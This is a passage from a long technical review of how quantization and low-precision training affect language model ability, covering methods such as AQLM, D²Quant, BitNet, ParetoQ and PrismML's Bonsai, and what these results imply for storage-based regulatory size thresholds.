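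*Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2024) extended this idea with AQLM, a method that can represent each group as the sum of entries from several codebooks. AQLM first sorts the groups into clusters and uses the cluster centers as the first codebook, then builds each later codebook from the errors that remain. Next, it alternates between searching for better combinations of entries and adjusting the entries, aiming, like GPTQ, to preserve each layer's output. Finally, it tunes several layers together so that they can compensate for one another's errors.

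A codebook takes up the same space whether a matrix is large or small, so it adds more bits per weight in a small model. With 16-bit indexes, AQLM used 2.29 bits per weight for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and 2.07 for the 70-billion version.

Grouping helps because a codebook's entries can match the combinations of weights that are common in the model. Sukthanker and colleagues measured the benefit on Llama-3.1-8B at two bits per weight. Ordinary rounding left a squared error equal to 28% of the weights' squared size. Rounding each weight separately to the best possible set of four values, after a step that spreads out unusually large weights, left 11.8%. A codebook with eight weights per entry left 8.0%. For weights that follow a bell curve, no method that uses two bits per weight can get below 6.25%.

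### Eight and four bits

At eight bits, the choice of method hardly matters. Bohn, Dippold and colleagues (2026), in *LogbQuant*, compressed eight Qwen3 and Llama models with two methods and found that the compressed models nearly matched the 16-bit originals with either method. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports that eight bits are generally safe even when the model's intermediate results also use eight bits.

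Four-bit compression is nearly lossless if the method is good. Sukthanker and colleagues tested three recent models on seven question-answering tests. With the best 4-bit method, Phi-4-mini lost 1.7 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, lost 2.3. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found a similar gap on practical programming tasks: a 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at four bits and 81.3% at 16. These results broadly support the assumption in Epoch AI's gaming-card study that 4-bit copies perform about as well as the originals.

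Whether a 4-bit model is usable depends on how its weights are rounded. Bohn and colleagues also tried 4-bit rounding with evenly spaced values and a single scale for each weight matrix, rather than one for every small group. A few large weights then stretch the scale so far that most of the others round to nearly the same value. Even with GPTQ's corrections, Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, fell from 78.7% at eight bits to 24.7% at four. When Bohn and colleagues placed the available values closer together near zero, where most weights lie, the model scored 73.0% at the same nominal bit-width.

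Compression also damages very small models more easily. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and found almost no loss at six or eight bits. The 4-bit copies answered each question twice, with the options reordered the second time, which normally raises accuracy. They still scored 8.3 and 2.1 points below 8-bit copies that answered once.

### Below four bits

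Sukthanker and colleagues found a steep drop between four and two bits for methods that round each weight separately. Their averages for the seven question-answering tests, on which random guessing earns about 29%, were as follows:

| Model | 16 bits | Best 4-bit rounding | Best 2-bit rounding | 2-bit vector method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.0 | 69.3 | 29.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 65.1 |
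| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.6 | 70.3 | 29.4 | 66.0 |

The two-bit rounding methods in the table are recent and first spread out unusually large weights, but every model compressed with them still scored no better than guessing. The vector method, YAQA, kept about 90% of the original scores with roughly 2.26 effective bits, although Phi-4-mini and Llama lost far more when they had to write out solutions. When Sukthanker and colleagues used computer code instead of web pages as YAQA's sample text, Phi-4-mini's average fell from 63.3 to 55.9.

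D²Quant shows that methods without codebooks can also improve. Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *D²Quant*, made two changes to ordinary 2-bit rounding. First, they gave one type of matrix that tolerates rounding badly a second set of scales. The preceding layer can absorb these scales, so they take up no extra space. Second, they found that rounding the attention layers shifts the network's intermediate results in a consistent direction. They measured the average shift on sample text and added a correction for it. Their results for two models were:

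| Model | Version | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU | Average of seven commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 bits | 7.61 | 80.8 | 72.1 |
| | GPTQ, 2 bits | 11.13 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| | D²Quant, 2 bits | 9.71 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 bits | 6.24 | 63.3 | 69.1 |
| | GPTQ, 2 bits | 18.61 | 23.8 | 44.0 |
| | D²Quant, 2 bits | 11.54 | 28.9 | 51.0 |

D²Quant improved both models, but neither came close to matching its original version. Llama-3.1-8B still scored only a few points above guessing on MMLU. Qwen3-32B kept most of its score even with GPTQ, so two-bit rounding doesn't always eliminate most of a model's ability.

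Model size partly explains how much ability is lost. Within the Qwen3 family, D²Quant lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the commonsense tests by 11.1 points, the 14-billion model's by 9.9 and the 32-billion model's by 7.5. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fell from 75.3% to 40.5% on MMLU, much lower than the smaller Qwen3-32B's score.

Compression below two bits without full retraining loses even more ability. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) reduced a 4-billion-parameter model to three-valued weights. Its average across ten tests fell from 64.5% to 54.7%, and its WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 13.6 to 18.7. Bonsai keeps more of the original model's ability with similarly few bits, but such models belong with those trained for low precision.

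### When perplexity hides a loss

The D²Quant results also show why perplexity can't replace task scores. The 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B has almost the same perplexity as the uncompressed Qwen3-8B (9.71 and 9.72), but it scores 64.3% on MMLU, while Qwen3-8B scores 73.0%. A regulator who used effective parameter count would rate the compressed model at roughly 8 billion parameters by perplexity and considerably fewer by MMLU.

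Part of the mismatch probably comes from the sample text. Yan and colleagues chose the rounded weights using passages from WikiText-2, then measured perplexity on the same collection. On C4, a collection of general web pages, the compressed model's perplexity was 17.1, worse than the smaller model's 15.4. A company that wanted its compressed model to look good could easily choose sample text that resembles the test.

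Perplexity averages over every token. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the last word of a common phrase, while the answer to a question may depend on one or two difficult ones. A compressed model can therefore lose specific knowledge without much change in its perplexity.

A small rise in a model's error rate matters more when its answers are long. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 steps and one mistake spoils it. If the chance of a mistake at each step rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of finishing correctly falls from 37% to 14%, even though the average quality of each step would look almost the same. The effect may be smaller in practice because models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

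Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, tested 2-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out various stages of their compression method, which includes some retraining. The omissions hardly changed the model's average on seven standard multiple-choice question-answering tests, but they lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 43% to between 28% and 37%. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss losses in ability.

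There is good evidence for using perplexity. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments and found a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and average scores on four simple language tests. They preferred perplexity because it was less noisy. But their models ranged from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, and some had collapsed completely. A measure that easily distinguishes such different models can still miss a moderate difference between two copies of the same model.

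### The best use of a fixed number of bytes

A fixed amount of computer memory can hold either a large model with few bits per weight or a smaller model with more. For example, 60 billion parameters at four bits take up as much space as 30 billion at eight. To find out which choice gives the better model, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared several model families, including OPT and BLOOM, at 3 to 16 bits per weight.

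For a given total number of bits, scores rose as precision fell from 16 bits per weight to four, which left room for more parameters. At three bits, the trend reversed. Four bits was best for nearly every model family and size. Using more scaling factors also helped. Sharing each one among 64 weights instead of 1,024 added only 0.24 bits per weight, but improved some 4-bit models almost as much as a whole extra bit.

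Dettmers and Zettlemoyer mostly used simple rounding, and suggested that methods using sample text might change the result. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and six quantization methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and AQLM. They tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and OPT and Qwen3 models. Four bits per parameter again gave the best accuracy for a fixed total number of bits, though some larger models also did well at three.

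They explain the result by measuring how far each compressed model's predictions move from the original's. A 4-bit model moves slightly further from its original than an 8-bit model does, but it can have twice as many parameters in the same amount of storage, which outweighs the extra error. At two or three bits, the error is usually too large for more parameters to offset.

Ayadi and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty predicted its errors, using questions that contained typos, slang and emojis. Moderately sized 4-bit models did best on that test. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their uncertainty was a weaker predictor of their errors.

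The Qwen3 family makes the choice concrete. Ayadi and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and the 32-billion model at four bits as the same size, about 15 GB. The larger model starts with an MMLU score of 80.8%, against 73.0% for the smaller one, so it would stay well ahead after losing two points to 4-bit rounding. At half that size, the choice is between the 8-billion model at eight bits and the 32-billion model at two. Bohn and colleagues measured 74.5% for the smaller model, about ten points more than D²Quant's 64.3% for the larger. (The two teams may have run the test slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.)

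Ayadi and colleagues calculate these sizes from the labeled bit-widths, but real "4-bit" files are usually larger. The extra size reduces the advantage of four bits over 16 but probably doesn't eliminate it, since even a build with 5.235 bits per weight is less than a third the size of the 16-bit original.

In practical tests, too, larger compressed models often outperformed smaller uncompressed ones. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* found that a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters was more accurate, faster and smaller in bytes than a 16-bit model with 4 billion. *Bench360* (2025) compared the largest 16-bit and quantized models from several families that fit within 24 GB, and the quantized ones often scored higher. However, they sometimes took much more time and energy to run, over 350% more for one 32-billion-parameter model. Ayadi and colleagues' larger quantized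 model was instead the faster one, with the 4-bit Qwen3-32B producing 150 tokens per second and the 16-bit Qwen3-8B producing 110. The time and energy needed to run a compressed model depend on the hardware and software as well as the file size.

Models that reason at length also need memory for the KV cache. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found that a 4-billion-parameter model at four bits, limited to answers of 10,000 tokens, outperformed a 1.7-billion-parameter model at eight bits with 18,000 tokens. Once a model took up about as much memory as a 4-billion-parameter model at eight bits, extra memory helped more when used for longer answers than for more weights.

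Vector methods have begun to move the best bit width below four. Egiazarian and colleagues found that a strictly 2-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a higher (worse) perplexity than a 4-bit version of the 7-billion model of about the same size. At around 2.5 bits, the larger model matched a 5-bit version of the smaller one. At 2.76 bits, it had a lower perplexity than even the uncompressed 7-billion model, 4.94 against 5.12, in about a third of the space.

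*Tetra* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters at about 2.7 bits scored higher on MMLU than AWQ's 4-bit versions of the models one size smaller. The 8-billion-parameter file was 0.10 GB larger than its 4-bit counterpart, while the 14-billion-parameter file was 1.05 GB smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the study could not distinguish the larger models from the smaller ones. Its developers also chose the comparison after seeing their measurements, so the result needs confirmation. The best bit width may be even lower when models are trained for low precision, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) puts it at one or two bits for an 8 GB budget.

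### What this means for a limit on bytes

Suppose that a legislature uses the 20 GB threshold as a stand-in for 10 billion parameters at 16 bits. With fewer bits per weight, a developer can stay below it with a much larger model:

| Effective bits per weight | Largest model below 20 GB |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10 billion parameters |
| 8 | 20 billion |
| 5.235 (a typical "4-bit" build) | 31 billion |
| 4.25 | 38 billion |
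| 2.7 (Tetra) | 59 billion |

Compressing a finished model from 16 bits to about four reduces its ability so little that the developer would probably do it anyway to save memory. In practice, the 20 GB threshold would therefore apply only to models with more than about 30 to 40 billion parameters. A developer would gain nothing by going straight to two bits with simple rounding, because a smaller model at four bits would perform better in the same space.

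The legislature could instead assume that everyone uses 4.25 bits per parameter and lower the threshold to 5.3 GB. That would cover 4-bit models with more than 10 billion parameters, but also 16-bit models with more than about 2.7 billion. Developers of the smaller models could escape the rule by quantizing them with little loss, so the rule would mainly push those developers toward compression.

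A threshold that assumes 4.25 bits would also work only while four bits remained the practical limit. If Tetra's result holds up, a 16-billion-parameter model could fit below 5.3 GB and outperform the 10-billion-parameter model that the legislature had in mind. The legislature would have to lower the threshold each time compression improved, even if the models stayed the same.

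## How much ability survives when a model is trained for low precision

Compressing a finished model to two bits per weight or fewer usually removes much of its ability, because its developer trained the weights without accounting for rounding. Including rounding in the training can produce weights that still work after they are rounded. This lowers the practical limit from about four bits per weight to between one and two.

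### Training with the rounding switched on

Quantization-aware training repeats the following steps for each batch of text:

1. Make a rounded copy of the weights.
2. Run the text through the network using the rounded copy, and measure the prediction error.
3. Work out how a small change in each rounded weight would change that error.
4. Use the result to adjust the high-precision weight behind it.

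At the end, the developer throws away the high-precision weights and keeps the rounded ones.

Step 4 needs a trick. If w is a high-precision weight and ŵ is its rounded value, a tiny change in w normally leaves ŵ exactly where it was, so the true slope of the error with respect to w is almost always zero and training would stall. The usual solution, called the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when it computes the slope:

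∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ

where L is the prediction error.

BitNet, Microsoft's one-bit design, uses a very simple rounding rule, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) sets out. It subtracts the average of the weights, μ, and keeps only the sign of what is left. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *pQuant*, describe, training then multiplies the signs by the average magnitude, λ:

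ŵ = λ × sign(w − μ)

The five weights −0.40, 0.23, 0.06, −0.11 and 0.31 have an average of 0.018 and an average magnitude of 0.222. The weight 0.06 is above the average, so it is rounded to +0.222. If that value is too high and each training step lowers the high-precision weight by 0.01, the rounded weight keeps its sign for five steps. At the sixth, the high-precision weight reaches zero, which is below the group's average, and the rounded weight flips to about −0.21. Without the high-precision copy, these small adjustments could not accumulate.

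This method needs so much memory partly because it keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights. Zhang and colleagues keep 16-bit weights throughout training, along with 32-bit gradients and optimizer states.

### From BitNet to Bit-by-Bit

BitNet starts from random weights and uses the rounding from the first step of training. Zhang and colleagues collect published figures that suggest how much this helps at very low precision:

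| Approach | Share of the 16-bit model's score |
|---|---|
| BiLLM, compressing a finished model | 61.2% |
| PTQ1.61, compressing a finished model | 68.5% |
| Best result from retraining a finished model | 79.3% |
| BitNet, trained at one bit from the start | 90.1% |

BitNet b1.58, a ternary model, came close to its 16-bit counterpart at 3 billion parameters. Microsoft later released weights for a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, which the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes as performing strongly relative to full-precision models. These results come from different papers, so the gaps between them are approximate.

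BitNet is expensive because every new model needs its own full training run. According to Neurohive, the largest models trained this way have only about 2 billion parameters.

ParetoQ, which Liu and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, instead retrains a finished model. They found that down to three bits, retraining leaves the weights close to where they started, while at two bits and below it has to reorganize the network. A ternary ParetoQ model with 600 million parameters still outperformed an earlier ternary model with 3 billion. The original recipe uses 30 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 36 trillion used to train some current models.

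Zhang and colleagues studied why one-bit models trained from scratch still underperform. In a 3-billion-parameter BitNet, they found that the weights had become almost equally important, whereas ordinary models have a small share of especially important weights, which AWQ protects. They also found that one-bit models gain less from added parameters than 16-bit models do, which makes training very large one-bit models less promising.

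Their method, pQuant, gives part of each layer a small 8-bit branch alongside the one-bit weights. The branch holds 4 to 5% of the parameters, so the average is

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 8 = 1.28 bits per weight

for the smaller models and 1.35 for the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and trained BitNet and 16-bit models on the same data for comparison. With 100 billion training tokens, a pQuant model with 700 million parameters matched a BitNet with 1.3 billion. They also report matching 16-bit models after scaling the method up, for which they can add several 8-bit branches and let a router choose one per token. The extra branches take up storage even when the router doesn't choose them.

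In *Bit-by-Bit*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to make retraining more stable and less compute-intensive. Going straight to two bits often causes sudden jumps in the error, so they started at eight bits, then dropped to four and then two, letting the network adapt at each stage. With both the weights and the intermediate results at two bits, the WikiText-2 perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 5.47 to 7.72. Training used roughly 8 million tokens, 3,600 times fewer than the original ParetoQ recipe, and ran on a single GPU. Bit-by-Bit also outperformed ParetoQ in their tests, but they had shortened ParetoQ's training to match their own, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when ParetoQ gets its full training.

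Bit-by-Bit can train one set of weights to work at several precisions, because each shorter code is the beginning of a longer one. The 8-bit code 10110110 becomes 1011 at four bits and 10 at two. A developer could distribute one 8-bit file and let each user run the 2-bit version, which is a quarter of the size. A storage threshold would have to specify which of the two sizes counts.

The other detail is that this method increases the model's parameter count, which quantization usually doesn't do. When a channel contains unusually large values, Xu and colleagues replace it with two copies whose weights are about half as large. The output stays the same, but the weights are easier to round. For their two-bit models they split 10% of the channels, so the affected layers have about a tenth more weights than in the original.

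### Bonsai 27B

PrismML applied very low precision to a much larger model than the BitNet line had reached. It tested the two versions of Bonsai 27B on 15 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions, using software tools and reading images. It let the models reason at length before answering, and used the same hardware and scoring for the original and for conventional compressed builds. PrismML gives these averages:

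| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Bits per weight | Footprint | Average score | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.07 | 100% |
| Conventional "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 84.99 | 99.9% |
| Conventional "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.73 | 85.5% |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.49 | 94.6% |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.11 | 89.5% |

(The Bonsai footprints are the ideal ones. The ternary file that people could download in July took up about 7.2 GB.)

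The one-bit version of Bonsai outscores a conventional build 2.4 times its size. Unlike conventional builds, Bonsai uses the low-bit format even for the attention layers and the output head. It stores only the image-processing component at four bits.

At around four bits, special training can improve little because the conventional four-bit build loses almost nothing. A version of Google's Gemma-4-31B that went through quantization-aware training scored 83.41, against 84.58 for its original. Methods like PrismML's have an advantage below four bits, where ordinary rounding fails.

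Expressing a low-bit version's score as a share of the original model's score can make the loss seem smaller than it is. If the averages are treated as percentages of correct answers, the original gets 14.9% of the questions wrong. The ternary version gets 19.5% wrong, which is 31% more mistakes, and the one-bit version gets 23.9% wrong, which is 60% more. Scores also fall much more on tool use than on mathematics.

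PrismML prefers a measure of its own, "intelligence density":

density = −log₂(1 − score ÷ 100) ÷ size in GB

The one-bit version scores 0.530 and the original 0.051. This is useful for comparing models that have to fit on a phone, but it rewards shrinking so heavily that a 1 GB model with an average score of only 50 would get 1.0, nearly twice the best Bonsai. A regulator shouldn't mistake it for a measure of ability. (It is also different from the capability density in the densing law, which divides by parameters.)

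In September 2026, PrismML released a ternary version of a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports an average score of 83.9, which is 98.2% of the original's 85.4, and calls the result practically "lossless". Part of the improvement the company claims over July's 95% could come from easier or less sensitive tests, because it changed both the base model and the set of tests. The comparison with Qwen3.6-27B, the 54 GB model that PrismML had compressed in July, is more informative. At full precision it scored 83.6 on the new tests, slightly below the 5.9 GB model released in September.

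The download also reached the ideal size. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bonsai 2 27B*, reports a 5.9 GB file, although running it required PrismML's own version of the software.

All these scores are PrismML's own, and early users were less impressed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop*, reports that several people who tried Bonsai 2 found the claim of near-lossless compression exaggerated, and that the model got stuck in loops during long tasks. PrismML's later results support their criticism. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, which PrismML published on November 24, reports that Bonsai 2 scored 60.8 on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.6 for the original model, and that Bonsai 2.5 mostly closed this gap.

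Independent measurements of memory and speed are easier to find. *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models* (2025), since updated to include Bonsai, reports that the ternary 27B model needed about 7 GB on a machine with 32 GB of memory, which could not run the original. The ternary model produced 6 tokens per second on that machine and about 48 on a consumer graphics card.

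### What PrismML discloses about its method

PrismML's whitepaper on the 27B models covers architecture, training approach and evaluation, according to the company's *Technical references*. PrismML's announcement and model card describe the storage format precisely enough to check the arithmetic, but they don't explain how the company finds the low-bit weights, what data it uses or how much computing power the conversion takes. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit bonsai* (2026) calls the company's earlier 8-billion-parameter model a "proprietary 1-bit model design". Neurohive's summary of the whitepaper adds only that the conversion preserves the model's behavior, which describes the aim more than the method.

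The releases suggest that training matters a good deal. Bonsai 2.5 has the same base model, format and size as Bonsai 2, so its better scores on long tasks must come from how PrismML trained it. This makes it hard to tell what a model can do from "27 billion parameters at 1.7 bits" alone.

Without the compute figure, outsiders also can't confirm that PrismML stayed below the EU's one-third threshold for downstream modifiers, though it very probably did.

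### Models released in four-bit form

OpenAI and DeepSeek released the large models gpt-oss and V4-Pro mostly in four-bit form, and Moonshot AI did the same in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot used quantization-aware training late in development to bring the experts down to four bits, and reported the model's benchmark scores at that precision. The file for DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash is also far smaller than a 16-bit version would be.

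| Model | Total parameters | Released files | Average bits per parameter | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.83 billion | 65.3 GB | 4.5 | 234 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | about 594 GB | 4.8 | 2,000 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | about 763 billion | 511 GB | 5.4 | 1,526 GB |

For these models, the figures in the last column are only calculated. The developer may still have a high-precision copy from training, or may have deleted it. If a storage rule referred to a model's "original" or "uncompressed" size, there would therefore be no obvious file to measure.

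Outsiders also can't measure how much ability gpt-oss lost to rounding, because they have no 16-bit version to test. That hardly matters for deciding whether the released model is dangerous, since people use the four-bit model. It matters more for estimating how far such a model could shrink. Going from 4.5 bits per weight to Bonsai's 1.125 would make the gpt-oss file about four times smaller, compared with about 14 times for a 16-bit original.

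PrismML plans to try large models next. Its chief executive, Babak Hassibi, told TechCrunch that models with hundreds of billions of parameters may be even better suited to compression, according to InternetUA's *Потужний ШІ тепер важить менше за гру* (2026). He also accepted that some loss is unavoidable. His view of larger models fits the tests in which larger Qwen3 models lost less from two-bit rounding, but not what Zhang and colleagues found for one-bit models trained from scratch. It may be easier to convert a large finished model to low precision than to train one that way from the start.

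### The effective-parameter formula

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict these losses from a formula. They trained more than 465 small models at various precisions and found that low-precision training acts roughly like a reduction in the number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

N is the actual parameter count, P is the number of bits per weight, and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The full version multiplies this by similar terms for the precision of intermediate results and of the KV cache. The effective count then takes the place of N in the usual formula for a model's prediction error:

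L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. Each bit added to the weights helps less than the one before. With γ set to 2.5 for illustration, a model with 27 billion parameters would come out as follows:

| Bits per weight | Effective parameters | Footprint | Effective parameters per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27.0 billion | 54 GB | 0.5 billion |
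| 8 | 25.9 billion | 27 GB | 1.0 billion |
| 4 | 21.5 billion | 13.5 GB | 1.6 billion |
| 2 | 14.9 billion | 6.8 GB | 2.2 billion |
| 1 | 8.9 billion | 3.4 GB | 2.6 billion |

The last column increases from top to bottom, whatever the value of γ. If bytes are the only constraint, the best choice under the formula is a one-bit model with as many parameters as will fit. This broadly agrees with *1-Bit Wonder*, which puts the best precision at one or two bits. It conflicts with ParetoQ, where ternary, two-bit and three-bit models generally did better for their size than one-bit or four-bit ones. The formula is probably too generous to models at the lowest precisions, where training has to reorganize the network.

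Kumar and colleagues found that when training compute is the constraint instead, about seven or eight bits is the best choice, because a model trained at lower precision needs many more parameters to compensate.

The largest models tested had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion tokens, so applying the formula to a 27-billion-parameter model is a long extrapolation. The formula predicts error on ordinary text, and that measure can miss a loss of specific skills.

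### Whether heavily trained models compress worse

Kumar and colleagues also studied models that someone rounds only after training. The extra error they found follows this pattern:

added error = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)

with a, b, c and C all positive constants. More training data makes the damage worse, and more parameters make it milder. The likely reason is that a heavily trained model packs more into each weight, which leaves less slack for rounding to remove. Beyond a certain point, they found, further training makes the *compressed* model worse even while the original keeps improving.

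If this holds at full scale, it would limit how much small models can gain from combining longer training with quantization, the two developments that most weaken size thresholds.

Later work partly supports it. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang et al., 2024) examined more than 1,500 compressed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Small models with a lot of training lost the most ability, and large models with little training lost the least. But *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), which followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, attributes much of the damage to how developers usually adjust the weights, in smaller and smaller steps toward the end of training. The error from rounding grew as the steps shrank, largely regardless of how much data the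 model had been trained on.

The second explanation would be better for compression, because a developer can change the training schedule without giving up any data. Under either explanation, the effect hasn't yet made four-bit models impractical. Qwen3.6-27B was almost certainly trained on trillions of tokens, and the conventional "4-bit" build still kept 99.9% of its average score. The problem is likely to be more serious at two bits, and quantization-aware training is designed to avoid it.

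### How many bits of knowledge a parameter can hold

No training method can make a model store more bits of information than its weights contain, because n bits can take only 2^n different values. A model that must know k bits of facts without looking them up therefore needs at least k bits of weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much information a parameter holds by training models on invented biographies (*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*). Because they had generated the names, birthdays and employers at random, they could calculate exactly how many bits the facts contained. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and those that saw it 100 times stored about one. Rounding the weights to eight bits after training made no difference, but rounding them to four reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

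Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, and found that they could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8. Most of the bits in a 16-bit weight therefore do very little to store facts, which helps explain why quantization works as well as it does.

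At two bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model could store up to 54 billion bits of facts, or 6.75 GB. Ternary Bonsai takes up 5.9 GB (47 billion bits) and the one-bit version 3.9 GB (31 billion bits). If Qwen3.6-27B stored as many facts as it could, neither version could hold them all, and the one-bit version would lose at least 43% of them. If the capacity were 3.6 bits per parameter, the loss would be larger.

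A real model may store far fewer facts than it has room for, because its training text mentions many facts only a few times. General tests also ask mostly about well-known facts. Ternary Bonsai still scored 88.05 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, against 93.42 for the original. A test of obscure facts, like the one Li used to estimate model sizes, would show more clearly how close such models are to their storage limit.

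The floor applies to the information stored in a model, and nobody has a comparable estimate for reasoning. The number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning tests has been falling quickly, which suggests that current models have far more parameters than the minimum reasoning requires.

Even for knowledge, the floor is too low to make a convenient threshold. If a legislature wanted to cover every file that could hold as many facts as a 10-billion-parameter model, at two bits per parameter, it would have to set the threshold at 20 billion bits, or 2.5 GB. That would cover both versions of Bonsai 27B, but also any ordinary 16-bit model with more than 1.25 billion parameters.

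## Which abilities are lost first, and what can restore them

Lawmakers usually worry about particular abilities, such as hacking, and a compressed model can lose much more of one ability than its average score suggests. The one-bit version of Bonsai 27B keeps 89.5% of the original model's average score, but PrismML's results vary widely by type of task.

| Type of task (number of tests) | Original | Ternary | One-bit | Share kept at one bit |
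|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 96.2% |
| Coding (3) | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 92.3% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (2) | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 88.3% |
| Following instructions (2) | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 83.9% |
| Tool calling (2) | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 82.5% |
| Reading images (2) | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 82.1% |

Tool calling means issuing commands to other software, such as a search engine or a booking system. PrismML says tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision". This is roughly accurate for the ternary version, which loses six points, but not for the one-bit version, which loses 14. Seven of the 15 tests cover mathematics or coding, where the losses are smallest, which raises the overall average.

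The mathematics tests may also be too easy to show the full loss. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, the one-bit version gets 8.3% of the mathematics questions wrong, compared with 4.7% for the original. That is 77% more mistakes, slightly more than the 70% increase for tool calling. The drop in points might have been bigger on harder problems.

### Answering questions and writing out solutions

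Sukthanker and colleagues compressed models to about two bits with YAQA, the vector method, and found a sharper split between the seven question-answering tests and two tests of generation. In the generation tests, the model has to write out a solution to a school mathematics problem or write a short program.

| Model | Question answering kept | Generation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 89% | 51% |
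| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91% | 100% |

The mixture-of-experts design can't fully explain the difference between Qwen3-30B-A3B and the other two models, which are dense. OLMoE also uses that design but kept only about 64% of its generation score.

The table also slightly overstates what any one compressed model keeps, because Sukthanker and colleagues chose the best sample text for each column separately. When they compressed Phi-4-mini using web pages, it kept 89% of its question answering but only 17% of its generation. When they used reasoning examples instead, it kept 82% and 51%. Whoever compresses a model can therefore partly choose which abilities it keeps without changing the file size.

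Brief training after compression can restore some of the lost ability. Sukthanker and colleagues trained the compressed models to imitate the originals, changing only the entries in the codebook. This doesn't increase the file size, and for Phi-4-mini it needs about 9 GB of memory, a sixth of what full retraining takes. On the version compressed with reasoning examples, it raised the mathematics score from 54.1 to 62.5 and the programming score from 20.7 to 36.6, which together bring generation up to 68% of the original's level. It also lowered the model's score for following instructions from 32.2 to 27.7.

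Whether a model had been compressed with web pages or mathematics text, training it on the other kind restored more of its generation ability than training it on the same kind.

Changing a model's settings can also restore some of its lost ability. A two-bit Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 40.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 72.1% for the original, and often fell into loops. Penalizing repetition raised its score to 63.4% and the original's to 77.1%, shrinking the gap from 31.6 points to 13.7. Anyone who runs the model can change this setting without altering the weights. A regulator who tests a compressed model only with its default settings could therefore underestimate its abilities considerably.

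### Using tools over many steps

Even at four bits, a good final score can hide a loss of reliability. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer service agents in simulated shops and telephone companies. Each agent talked to a simulated customer and used software tools to resolve the request. They ran each combination of model, setting and precision about 456 times.

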